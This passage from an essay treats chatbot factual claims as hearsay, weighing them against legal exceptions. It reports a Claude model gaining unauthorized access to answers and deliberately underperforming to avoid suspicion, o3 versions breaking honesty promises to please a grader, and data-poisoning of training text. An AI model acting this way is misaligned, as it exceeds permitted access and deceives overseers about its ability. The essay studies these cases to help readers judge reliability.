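Here m is the number of possible wrong answers to each question (364 for a birthday), N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how far the model's output departs from its training text. With a singleton rate of 0.20 and N at 100 million, the second term is about 0.005 and the third about 0.015. If δ is zero, the minimum error rate is therefore 18%. The paper also proves that a suitable algorithm can keep the error rate to about 20%, so the rule of thumb is close to exact under these conditions.

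The number of birthdays the model saw once is an estimate of how many it never saw. An algorithm that memorized every birthday after a single mention would get the ones it saw once right, but it would still be wrong about 20% of the time, on birthdays it never saw. Real models can do worse, because they often fail to retain what they have seen once, as in Khalifa and colleagues' experiment.

The proof compares producing statements with sorting them into true and false. It starts with a pile that is half true statements from the training text and half errors picked at random. Each statement is labeled true if the model gives it a probability higher than 1 divided by the number of possible errors, and false otherwise. If this mislabels a share *e* of the pile, the model must produce errors at a rate of roughly 2*e* or more. For people whose birthdays never appeared in training, sorting can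 do no better than chance, so *e* is about one half and nearly every birthday the model produces for them is false.

A model can escape the theorem's conclusion if δ is large. The statements to which the model gives a probability above that threshold make up some share of its output and some share of the training text, and δ is the difference between the two shares. First-stage training tends to keep δ small, because whenever it is not zero, scaling those probabilities slightly up or down would improve the model's predictions. A base model with a small δ is calibrated in a weak, technical sense, which concerns the probabilities inside the model and has little to do with whether a chatbot sounds suitably unsure.

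The theorem makes several other assumptions:

- Each correct answer is random and unconnected to the others. Birthdays come close to this. The treaty date does not, since a text saying that the Thirty Years' War began in 1618 more or less gives it away.
- The training text contains no errors.
- There is only one way to state each fact.
- Questions come up with the same frequency as in the training text.

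Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the last three assumptions fail. For an individual reader, though, a failure of the assumption about frequency can mean either more errors or fewer. Someone who asks only about celebrities will see far fewer than 20% of birthdays wrong, and a genealogist will probably see far more.

The theorem counts "I don't know" as a valid answer, so a model that always gave that answer would never be wrong. It would also have a δ of 1 if its training text never contained that answer, and the theorem would then guarantee nothing. Abstentions in the training text also lower the singleton rate, which would have been 10% if half of the 20 million once-only birthdays had instead been examples of someone saying that they didn't know. Kalai and colleagues stress that errors are inevitable only for base models. They point out that a database of questions and answers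 combined with a calculator would never state a falsehood if it said "I don't know" to everything else. The chatbots that people use have all been through post-training, and developers can use that stage to teach abstention, though only tests can show how far they have succeeded.

By the same argument, accuracy should vary with how common a fact is. The 20% is an average of two very different groups. The error rate is close to zero for people whose birthdays the model has learned and, if it answers, above 99% for people whose birthdays were not in its training text. Kalai and colleagues observe that large models seldom err on facts that texts mention often, such as Einstein's birthday or the title of his dissertation. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, regard the prevalence of rare facts as a more fundamental cause of false output than outdated training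 data or prompts designed to cause errors. The effect is hard to measure precisely in the leading commercial models because their developers do not publish the training text, so outsiders cannot count how often a fact appears in it. A reader has to estimate this from the kind of fact: the treaty date surely appears often, while the researcher's birthday may well not appear at all.

### Ambiguity

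A model can confuse two researchers who share a name, because the name is the same string of tokens for both, and training text about either one affects what the model is likely to write after it. If a question asks for a researcher's birthday and gives only the name, the model will probably answer with the birthday of the better-documented researcher, whichever one the user meant.

Kalai and colleagues discuss a simple case of the problem, the *trigram* models that were dominant in the 1980s and 1990s. These models predicted each word from only the two words before it. Suppose two sentences are equally common, one beginning "She lost it and was completely out of" and the other "He lost it and was completely out of". The next word should be "her" in the first and "his" in the second, but a trigram model makes the same prediction for both because the last two words are the same, so it will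 be wrong at least half the time. Current models take the whole conversation into account, so a user can often help them distinguish two people with the same name by adding an employer or a field of study, provided that the training text made the same distinction.

Answers can also mislead by leaving out facts, such as the level of kidney function below which a dose limit applies. Newer models are not always better in this respect. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests models, reports in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a test of questions and answers about software. The firm found that the new model was more likely to omit key facts. The test did not cover medicine, but omissions are hard to spot in any field because the reader sees only a shorter answer.

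Sometimes a model answers a different question from the one the user asked. Kalai and colleagues give the example "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" The two weigh the same, but a question in that form may be rare in training text, and some models get it wrong. The researchers call this distribution shift, meaning that the question differs from the training data. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wants. This is one commentator's impression, although he reports that most feedback on the model has been negative.

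The question can also be at fault. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) revised questions in its main test of factual knowledge that were ambiguous or contained errors. Some answers that earlier versions of the test marked wrong may have been reasonable replies to a bad question. Users also write ambiguous questions, without a test designer to correct them.

### Insincerity

Training can reward a model's output for reasons other than truth. Whether or not the model believes anything, its output may then mislead readers much as an insincere witness does by saying something they do not believe. The rewards that matter here are for guessing, agreeing with the user, and satisfying a grader.

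Kalai and colleagues compare models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Guessing an unknown birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than a blank earns. They prove that under such grading, abstaining is never the best strategy, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. They also checked ten widely used tests of language models. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave to a fair answer containing false statements. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that sometimes answers "I don't know", so developers who want to top the rankings have a reason to prefer the one that guesses. Several of these tests also use a language model as the grader, which may occasionally mark a confident wrong answer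 as correct.

The remedy they propose is to subtract points for errors and announce the penalty in the question. The model would be told to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, with a penalty of t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer and no points for abstaining. If p is the chance that an answer is right, its average score is

p − (1−p) × t/(1−t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With t at 0.9 the penalty is 9 points. An answer with a 60% chance of being right would then lose 3 points on average, while one with a 95% chance would gain half a point.

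This incentive also helps explain why false answers are so specific. "September 30" can earn a point where "sometime in autumn" would probably earn none. An exact date from a human witness suggests a clear memory, but a model may give one only because specific answers earned points.

*Sycophancy* is the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and an answer that agrees with the user can earn a good rating without being right. If someone asks, "The Peace of Westphalia was in 1649, wasn't it?", the wording encourages the model to say yes. Sohn and Buckley see the same weakness in witnesses, whose stories change with leading questions and listeners' reactions. They don't measure how often it affects models, and the size of the effect probably depends on how well the model has learned the fact. The correct date,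 1648, is so well documented that the wording of a question is unlikely to change the model's answer. Wording would much more easily change its answer about a researcher's birthday, so it is safer to ask for the date than to suggest one.

A model can also learn to aim for a high score from the grader used in training. In reinforcement learning, a common method of post-training, the grader is often a program or another model, and training makes high-scoring output more likely. A model that aims for a high score behaves just like one that does what the developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what they want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, presents a way to tell the two apart.

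Researchers took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run aimed at improving capabilities, without safety training. They further trained two copies of each version on invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who prefer honesty. For the other, these preferences were swapped. Each copy then had to do a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

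The late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. Across 14 coding tests, the late version was more likely than the early one to adopt whatever code style the grader preferred, according to the documents. Its behavior changed comparatively little when users' and developers' preferences conflicted and no grader was involved.

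It is uncertain how much this matters for a claim about a treaty or a drug, because the experiment involved coding tasks and promises, and the versions of o3 had not been through the safety training that a released model would get. But Højmark and colleagues doubt that standard safety training is enough to remove the tendency, since a model that seeks approval can score as well in that training as one that behaves as intended. They also suspect that the documents' frequent mentions of honesty made all the copies more honest, which may have affected the results.

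In a case from Anthropic's own documentation, a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks." That looks a lot like ordinary insincerity. For everyday factual questions, the more relevant danger is that a model trained with a flawed grader will learn to produce what looks correct. If the grader could not check a researcher's birthday, for example, a confident, complete but false date would score as well as the true one.

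### How often models are wrong without looking anything up

Artificial Analysis runs a test called AA-Omniscience, which measures how well models recall facts in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Its best-known result is a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread as the share of all answers that were false. In November 2026 the firm reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

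Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, which include wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. In other words, it is the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it guessed wrong instead of holding back. Someone with an answer in hand needs a different number, the share of the answers given that are wrong. If a is accuracy, the share of all questions that the model answered correctly, and h is the hallucination rate, that share is

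(1−a)h / (a + (1−a)h)

Suppose a model has an accuracy of 0.6 and a hallucination rate of 0.5. Out of 100 questions, it answers 60 correctly. Of the other 40, it answers 20 wrongly and does not fully answer the remaining 20. The user receives 80 definite answers, and 20 of them are wrong, which is 25% rather than the 50% a reader might expect from the hallucination rate.

Artificial Analysis has published enough figures to repeat the calculation for several real models. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives both numbers for two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon. For two Anthropic models, one number is missing but can be calculated from the test's net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

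| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Share of given answers that are wrong | Questions with no answer or only a partial one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 4% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 7% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% (calculated) | 50% | 21% | 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 69% (calculated) | 24% | 10% |

The model that answered the most questions correctly also had the highest share of wrong answers among those it gave. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% of the questions right, but about one in four of its answers was false. Gemini 4 Argon got only 48% right and gave no full answer to half of the questions, but only about one in 24 of its answers was wrong. For someone who already has an answer, a model's tendency to abstain matters more than how much it knows, so the same claim deserves more trust from Argon than from Fable 5.1. Someone still choosing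 a model to consult might reasonably prefer the one that gets more questions right.

Artificial Analysis gave no accuracy figure for GPT-6.2 Astra in its November article, but ranked it second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2. If that puts it above Fable 5.1's 68%, at most about 22% of the answers it gave were wrong, which is still a lot but well below 59%.

These percentages apply to the questions on the test, which are harder than most of what people ask. In October the firm removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. The error rates in the table are probably far too high for the date of a famous treaty and may be too low for an obscure birthday. The firm also publishes scores by field, and its health scores would be a better, though still rough, guide to the question about the dose than the overall figure.

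Making some of the test's questions public seems to have made little difference to scores, even though models might have memorized the answers in training. Artificial Analysis compared the public and private questions across 86 models and found an average difference in net score of only 0.2 points, with models doing slightly better on the private questions.

Models have improved quickly on this kind of test. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of the 40 models tested on the first version, which Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025, had a net score above zero. The other 36 gave no more right answers than wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro led with 13 points. By late October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 54 on the harder version.

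Some incentives are changing too. Artificial Analysis now counts AA-Omniscience toward its overall ranking of models, with 10% of the total for accuracy and 5% for a low hallucination rate. Under those weights, the model in the worked example, with 60% accuracy and a 50% hallucination rate, would raise its score by answering one more question only if the answer had about a 78% chance of being right. This is much stricter than an exam on which any guess is better than a blank. But several of the most capable models still guess on at least half of the questions that they cannot answer correctly. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had hallucination rates of 50% in October, and GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% in November.

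## Testing a claim against the exceptions to the hearsay rule

A model's score on a factual test averages over many kinds of question, so it is a poor guide to any single claim. Courts have to judge statements one at a time, and their exceptions to the hearsay rule record the circumstances in which they have thought an absent speaker worth believing.

John Henry Wigmore, whose 1904 treatise shaped American evidence law, identified two grounds for the exceptions. The first is necessity. The speaker is dead or missing, or nothing as good is available, so the court must accept the statement or do without it. The second is that the statement was made in circumstances that make it trustworthy, so cross-examination would add little. The drafting committee's notes in the U.S. Code's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2021) reflect both grounds. The exceptions in Rule 803 apply even if the speaker could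 come to court, because the committee thought the circumstances made the statements trustworthy enough. Those in Rule 804 apply only if the speaker is unavailable. For these, the committee preferred live testimony but would accept hearsay of a certain quality rather than lose the evidence completely.

Both rules still require the declarant to have firsthand knowledge, and a model has no firsthand knowledge of treaties, birthdays or drugs. This seems to rule out models, but the law relaxes the requirement in places. People may state their own date of birth, for example, although nobody remembers being born. Courts also accept some things that a whole community believes, without asking which member saw what. These exceptions are the most likely to fit a claim from a model's weights.

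### Reputation, directories and textbooks

Rule 803 lets a court hear evidence of reputation on several subjects, including births and marriages, land boundaries, a person's character, and historical events important to a community, state or nation. The committee's reasoning, taken from Wigmore, is that on some subjects people are likely to have asked questions, those who knew the facts are likely to have answered, and the community will have discussed the answers, so its conclusion is probably right. The court does not need to identify a speaker, because the discussion has already partly tested the claim, as cross-examination would.

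A model's knowledge of the Peace of Westphalia is roughly the treaty's reputation among people who write about it. Historians have studied the date and corrected each other's mistakes, so Wigmore's reason applies well. Rule 803(19) also covers the little-known researcher's birthday, because it includes reputation about a person's birth among family, associates or the community. But a reputation has to exist first, and the researcher's relatives and colleagues may know the date without ever having written it down anywhere a model could learn it.

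Rule 803(17) admits market quotations, directories and other compilations on which the public or a particular occupation generally relies. According to the notes in the U.S. Code, their trustworthiness comes from that reliance and from the compiler's motive to keep it by being accurate. Many people also rely on chatbots, and developers want them to continue, but reliance is a good sign of accuracy only where mistakes come to light. The publisher of a telephone directory compiles it entry by entry, and callers soon discover a wrong number. A model's developer has no list of entries to check, and someone who copies a false birthday from a chatbot into a family tree may never find out.

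Learned treatises, such as medical textbooks, come under Rule 803(18). Their authors write mainly for other professionals, who can expose mistakes, and have reputations to protect. A dose that appears in many such books has been through a lot of scrutiny, and a model trained on them gets some of the benefit. But the committee also saw that even an accurate treatise may mislead non-experts, who may misunderstand it or apply it to the wrong case. So the rule admits a passage only when an expert is on the stand to explain it, and the jury may hear the passage read but may not take the book away. The claim about the kidney patient raises the same problem, because the figure of 1,000 milligrams might be quoted correctly from a reliable book and still be wrong for a patient whose kidneys are worse than the book assumed.

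### Misconceptions and planted repetition

Wigmore's argument depends on people having looked into a claim, but a claim can spread without anyone checking it. Many people have written that humans use only 10% of their brains, and most were repeating what they had heard. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested models on 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. The best model answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. A model that learns its training text better also learns the text's mistakes better. Those models are very old, and post-training has since removed many of the errors that people have noticed.

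Someone can also create repetition on purpose. A Moscow-based network of websites called Pravda republishes huge numbers of pro-Kremlin stories, and some researchers suspect it is aimed more at AI systems than at people. In March 2025 the news-rating company NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories from the network and found that they repeated the falsehoods about a third of the time. *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower rate. The four chatbots in that study repeated disinformation in 5% of answers and referred to Pravda sites in 8%, usually with a warning that the material was disputed or unverified.

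The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. NewsGuard used leading questions and requests a propagandist might make, as well as neutral questions. Alyukov and colleagues think the failures they saw came mostly from *data voids*, subjects on which reliable outlets have published little, and less from successful manipulation. On this account, AI models are most likely to repeat a planted story when little else has been written on its subject. Thomas Germain, a BBC journalist, demonstrated this in February 2026 by publishing a made-up ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself at the top. No one had written anything to contradict him, and within a day ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating the ranking.

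These tests involved products that could search the web, so they provide little evidence about how planted text affects a model's weights. Alber and colleagues studied that directly in *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks* (2025) by replacing 0.001% of the tokens in a training set with medical misinformation. Models trained on this data were more likely than uncorrupted models to produce harmful medical content, but did about as well on standard medical tests. The models were small by commercial standards, and developers of large ones filter their training text. Still, the experiment shows why a good overall score can't rule out a planted error about a particular drug.

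The law of reputation partly guards against planted claims by requiring that a reputation about a land boundary arise before the dispute, when nobody yet had a reason to invent it. The exception for old documents, Rule 803(16), has a similar basis. The committee cited a case in which a court admitted a 58-year-old newspaper story, and noted that age gives some assurance that a document predates the controversy. In 2017, the drafters limited the exception to documents from before 1998 because they feared that large amounts of unreliable electronic text would become admissible just by getting old.

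Readers can apply the idea by asking whether a claim was settled before anyone had a reason to promote it, as the date of the Peace of Westphalia was. Repetition deserves much less weight when the claim is about a current war or a politician facing an election, because people had reasons to promote it from the start. Similarly, a large share of what has been written about a new drug may be the manufacturer's marketing.

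### Routine records

Under Rule 803(6), a court may admit a business's records if someone with knowledge supplied the information at or near the time of the event, the business kept the record in the course of a regular activity, and making such records was its regular practice. The opposing side can have a record excluded by showing that its source or preparation was untrustworthy. The rule's advisory committee listed several explanations for why such records are unusually reliable: systematic checking, the habits of precision that regular work produces, the business's own reliance on the records, and any duty employees have to be accurate.

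A chatbot answers questions routinely, but that doesn't mean anyone routinely checks its answers. The closest equivalent to a business record is the output of a model that does one narrow job inside an organization. Suppose a company uses a model to copy due dates from invoices, and its accounts department pays by those dates. Suppliers would complain about late payments, someone would trace the errors, and after a year the company would have good reason to trust the next date. That would not be a reason to trust the same model on a researcher's birthday. The Pace Haub Advocacy blog notes another obstacle to treating AI output as a business record in court, which is that a human custodian must vouch for the record's regularity and trustworthiness. A private reader would similarly need to know that somebody checks this kind of output and what they have found.

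Two old cases show the limits of the business records exception. In *Johnson v. Lutz* (1930), New York's highest court excluded a police report based on what a bystander had told the officer. The officer had a duty to be accurate but the bystander did not, so even a perfect transcription could not make the information reliable. Similarly, a model might reproduce a forum post about a drug exactly, but the stated dose would be only as reliable as the person who posted it. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of a railroad engineer's report on an accident at a crossing, because the railroad had prepared it for litigation and not for running trains. The lower court had called the engineer's statement "dripping with motivations to misrepresent." A model's answers deserve a milder form of the same suspicion when training has shaped them to please a grader.

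Rule 803(7) also allows a hotel's register, if it lists every guest, as evidence that a person whose name is missing did not stay there. This reasoning works only if the record would normally have contained the entry. Models sometimes make similar claims, such as that a researcher never published on a subject or that a drug has no known interaction with another. But a model's weights are not a complete register of anything, so the absence of an obscure publication or interaction from them is very weak evidence that none exists.

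### Statements against interest

Rule 804(b)(3) admits a statement so damaging to the speaker's finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it was true. The speaker must be unavailable, and in a criminal case a statement that exposes the speaker to prosecution needs corroboration. Washington State used this exception to play Sylvia Crawford's tape, because she had admitted leading her husband to Lee's apartment, which could have made her an accomplice.

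A model cannot make a statement against its financial or legal interest, but training pushes it toward agreeing with the user and toward guessing. Output that goes against those tendencies can be informative for a similar reason. Suppose a user is unsure between two dates and asks, "It was 1649, wasn't it?" Suppose also, with invented numbers, that the model agrees 90% of the time when the suggested date is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong. Its agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 3 and would raise a credence of 0.5 in that date to 0.75. Its disagreement is stronger evidence, because it is seven times as likely when the date is wrong (70% against 10%), and would lower the same credence to about 0.13. But the disagreement counts mainly against the user's date, and any other date the model offers needs its own support.

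An admission of ignorance goes against the pressure to guess. "I don't know" from a model that usually guesses is good evidence that it has learned little about the researcher. The same answer is weaker evidence from a model that declines half of all hard questions. In either case, the admission is evidence only about the model and doesn't tell the reader the researcher's birthday.

The committee also warned that a confession can serve the speaker's interest, depending on the circumstances. A prisoner who admits guilt and implicates someone else may be trying to win favor with the authorities, whereas the same words to an acquaintance would probably qualify as a statement against interest. A chatbot's apology can also look like a confession. If a model immediately agrees when a user insists that its answer is wrong, the retraction comes from the model's tendency to please users and deserves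 little weight.

### Spontaneous statements

Two of the best-known exceptions have no useful counterpart in claims from the weights. A *present sense impression* is a description of an event given during it or immediately afterward (Rule 803(1)). The theory is that the speaker has had no time to make up a lie. An *excited utterance* is a statement about a startling event by someone still under the stress of it (Rule 803(2)). The theory is that excitement briefly keeps the speaker from reflecting, and therefore from lying. A model answering from its weights is neither observing an event nor under the stress of one. It does answer within seconds, but its speed is not evidence of truth, because it produces false birthdays as quickly as true ones.

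These exceptions are also poorly justified when applied to people. Posner attacked both in *United States v. Darnell Boyce*, a 2014 federal appeals case, while agreeing with the court's decision. A woman named Portis had told a 911 operator that Boyce had a gun. Boyce later wrote to her from prison, asking her to lie for him and explaining in detail how to do it, and she took back her story. Neither side called her to testify. The prosecution instead used the recording of her call, which the trial court admitted under both exceptions.

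Judge Posner accepted that her words met the definitions but doubted that either exception should exist. Courts had stretched "immediately" to cover gaps of 10, 16 and even 23 minutes, and people often lie without preparation anyway. He gave the example of meeting an acquaintance with a hideous new dog and telling him at once that it was beautiful. He also cited research suggesting that it takes less than a second to make up a lie. Excitement may discourage invention, but it can also distort what a person notices. Posner thought both exceptions rested only on "judicial habit." The federal rules committee took the criticism seriously enough to put the case on its April 2014 agenda (U.S. Courts, 2014).

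Many readers take a quick, fluent answer as a sign of knowledge, much as courts have taken a quick statement as a sign of honesty. Readers have even less reason to do this when the answer comes from a model.

### Statements by the opposing party

If a driver says after a crash that he ran a red light, the injured person can use the remark against him in court. Federal law does not class this as hearsay. Rule 801(d)(2), as given in the University of Iowa's *Article VIII. Hearsay (Rules 801-807)*, also covers statements by someone whom the party authorized to speak on the subject, and by the party's employees and agents about matters within their job. The rule is based on fairness, and nobody has to show that the statement was reliable. A party can hardly complain about being unable to cross-examine himself, and he is free to explain what he meant.

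The corresponding question for models is who is responsible for a claim. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia heard a complaint from Jake Moffatt. Air Canada's website chatbot had told him he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website and ordered it to compensate him. The case was not decided under the hearsay rule, and US courts would have to decide whether a chatbot can count as a company's agent under Rule 801(d)(2). But it does show that a company can be responsible for a false claim, since Moffatt won because the chatbot had been wrong.

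A company that may have to pay for its chatbot's errors has a reason to prevent them, so the chatbot's claims about the company's prices might deserve slightly more trust. This applies only to subjects on which the company could be held liable, which probably don't include historical dates such as that of the Peace of Westphalia.

### Hearsay within hearsay

A document often contains statements by several people. When one statement repeats another, Rule 805 admits them only if each qualifies under an exception or exclusion. The notes in the U.S. Code give the example of a hospital record that states a patient's age as his wife reported it. The hospital's entry qualifies as a routine record, but the wife was not doing work for the hospital, so her statement needs a separate basis, such as the exception for family history or the one for information given for medical treatment.

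A claim from the weights always has at least two links, because a person wrote something and a model learned from it, and usually there are more. The researcher may have told a conference organizer their date of birth, the organizer may have typed it into a biography, and another site may have copied the biography before a developer collected that page. If a language model wrote one of the pages, the chain includes a second model. Rule 804(b)(4) would easily admit the researcher's own statement, since it accepts what unavailable people have said about their own birth. But that covers only the first link, and the reader also needs a reason to trust the organizer, the copying site and the model.

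A chain of hearsay can be unreliable even when each link is good. If each of three links passes on the right date 90% of the time, and the errors are independent and never cancel out, the final date is right about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The treaty date is much more reliable because it reaches the model by many routes, and a typing error in one book does not affect the others. But counting pages can exaggerate this advantage. A thousand pages copied from one biography share its mistakes, so together they provide little more evidence than the biography itself.

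### The residual exception and a checklist

Rule 807, the *residual exception*, provides for trustworthy hearsay that fits none of the standard exceptions. The statement must have "sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness" in light of all the circumstances and any corroborating evidence. It must also be better evidence on the point than anything else the party offering it could obtain through reasonable efforts. That party must give the other side notice.

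A 2019 amendment made the rule more useful as a model for ordinary reasoning. Before then, courts had to decide whether a statement was as trustworthy as hearsay admitted under the standard exceptions. The committee concluded that this comparison gave judges no guidance, because those exceptions vary widely in reliability and some have nothing to do with it. Judges now decide directly whether the statement is trustworthy. Capra, in *Expanding (or Just Fixing) the Residual Exception to the Hearsay Rule*, reports that most of the experts at an October 2016 conference reviewed a working draft of the amendment favorably, and that one aim was to admit more hearsay if it was reliable.

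The amended rule also allows a court to consider whether a statement is a "near miss" of a standard exception, and a court that does so should take into account why it misses. The same approach works well for the three claims. The treaty date nearly qualifies as reputation about a historical event, but misses because it comes from a model, which could misstate the reputation. That is a small defect for such a widely documented date. The dose nearly qualifies as a statement in a learned treatise, but misses because no expert is there to apply it, which is the danger the treatise rule guards against. The birth date resembles a statement of family history, but misses because it may not come from anyone who knew the researcher.

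England went further and stopped excluding hearsay in civil cases. The court hears it and decides how much weight it deserves. Section 4 of the *Civil Evidence Act 1995* tells judges to consider anything that bears on reliability, and lists six matters in particular:

- (a) whether the party could reasonably have produced the original speaker as a witness;
- (b) whether the speaker made the statement at the time of the events;
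- (c) whether it is multiple hearsay;
- (d) whether anyone involved had a motive to conceal or misrepresent;
- (e) whether the statement was an edited account, or one made together with someone else or for a particular purpose;
- (f) whether the circumstances suggest an attempt to prevent a proper evaluation of its weight.

The list has also been useful outside civil trials. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Law Sheets No 4 Hearsay Evidence* (2020) advises coroners, who investigate deaths, that the list may help them assess an important piece of hearsay, especially a controversial one.

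Most of these matters apply to a model's claim after some translation. Together with Rule 807 they give six questions:

1. **Better evidence.** Could I find a good source with reasonable effort?
2. **Scrutiny.** Have many people who were in a position to know written about this, and would someone have corrected a mistake?
3. **Time and distance.** Could the fact have changed since people wrote about it, and how many hands has it probably passed through?
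4. **Motive.** Would anyone gain by spreading a false version, and would a made-up answer have earned as much reward in training as a true one?
5. **Shaping.** Did the question suggest the answer, or has someone shortened the answer or passed it on without the question?
6. **Corroboration.** Does anything I know independently of the model support it?

The first question comes from factor (a) and from the second condition of Rule 807. The committee kept that condition in 2019 so that parties would not use the residual exception to get around the other hearsay exceptions. For a reader, it instead prevents a long analysis of a claim that a minute's search would settle. Factor (f) becomes part of the fifth question, which covers answers forwarded without the prompt.

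A reader has to be stricter than a judge in one respect. A judge deciding whether to admit a statement under Rule 807 ignores the credibility of the witness who repeats it in court, because the jury can watch that witness under cross-examination. A model that repeats what people have written is in the position of that witness, but there is no separate jury, so the reader has to judge the model's credibility as well.

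| Question | Treaty date | Birth date | Dose limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better evidence | Easy to find, seldom needed | Perhaps a personal page, or the researcher | Easy to find: the drug's label or a pharmacist |
| Scrutiny | Extensive, over centuries | Little or none | Extensive for common uses, perhaps less for damaged kidneys |
| Time and distance | Cannot change; many separate routes | Cannot change; one route at most | Can change at any time |
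| Motive | Almost none | A guess may have scored as well as the truth | Marketing is possible; so is a rewarded guess |
| Shaping | Harmless unless the question is badly leading | Serious if the question suggested a date | Serious if the answer omits the level of kidney function |
| Corroboration | Fits the known dates of the Thirty Years' War | Usually nothing | Perhaps an earlier prescription |

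The treaty date easily passes the checklist, but the researcher's birth date does badly on scrutiny and corroboration. That result would change if the researcher turned out to be famous or the user found a university biography with the same date, so the user has to apply the checklist to the particular person rather than to birthdays in general.

The claim about the dose gets mixed results. It may well have had enough scrutiny for a quiz, but better evidence is easy to get, the limit may have changed, and a correct number could be dangerous if a detail is left out. Under Rule 807 the claim would fail because better evidence is available, however well it did on the other points. The patient should read the label or ask a pharmacist before considering how trustworthy the model is.

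A score out of six would be a mistake, because the importance of each question varies from claim to claim. A complete lack of scrutiny is enough to make the birth date untrustworthy, while a lack of corroboration would hardly matter for the treaty.

### Do the exceptions rest on evidence?

A serious objection is that the exceptions may not pick out reliable statements even when people make them. Sundby (2025) goes beyond Roth's complaint about tradition, writing that the federal evidence rules as a whole rest largely on untested assumptions about psychology. The exception for present sense impressions alone depends on three such assumptions: that prompt statements contain fewer memory errors, that they are less often lies, and that listeners can more easily detect the lies they do contain. Dying declarations have a similar weakness. Courts originally trusted them on religious grounds, and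 the House committee that reviewed the federal rules did not consider them among the most reliable kinds of hearsay.

Lau (2016), in *Review of Scientific Literature on the Reliability of Present Sense Impressions*, searched for evidence on behalf of the federal rules committee and found no research that directly tested the assumptions behind either of the exceptions Posner attacked. Related research gave mixed results. Lying is usually harder than telling the truth, and time pressure makes it harder still, so spontaneous statements may contain somewhat fewer lies. People observe an event more accurately when they pay attention to it, which supports the exception for present sense impressions, but strong emotion may impair perception, which weakens the case for excited utterances.

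Dunn (2019) argues that judges often already apply something like the residual exception and conceal this by citing the older exceptions. If so, the exceptions are partly labels for conclusions that judges have reached in other ways, and a reader would learn nothing by matching a model's claim to one of them.

The objection most weakens the exceptions that depend on a speaker's state of mind, such as shock or the fear of death. Those exceptions also have no counterpart in a model, so a reader of unsourced claims loses nothing by ignoring them. The idea behind statements against interest has somewhat better support. Lau reports that people tend to tell the truth by default when they have no motive to lie, and that some researchers think people lie by default when lying would benefit them. That is a reason to ask about motives, but it concerns people, and applying it to the pressures of a model's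 training is only an analogy.

Reputation, treatises and business records differ from the other exceptions because their reliability comes from other people being able to find and correct mistakes. A reader can look into that without a theory of the speaker's mind. Models have also been found to seldom err on facts that texts mention often, which gives some independent support for applying this reasoning to them. That support is imperfect because texts also mention planted stories often, and nobody has shown that working through a list like this one helps readers judge claims more accurately.

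Posner proposed letting the residual exception replace most of the hearsay rules. He would admit hearsay when it is reliable, when it would make a correct result materially more likely, and when the jury can understand its strengths and limitations. The last condition is the hardest to meet for someone with an unsourced claim from an AI model. A reader usually can't tell whether a date came from many histories or from none, and can ask only the model.

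## Questioning the model about its claim

The hearsay rule exists largely because nobody can cross-examine an absent speaker. A user can question a model, however, for as long as they like and with little effort. They can also start again in a new session that keeps nothing from the last one, which a lawyer cannot do with a witness. The federal rules committee nevertheless assumes that nobody can cross-examine a machine. Whether the committee is right depends on how much the model's answers reveal.

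### Earlier statements by a witness in court

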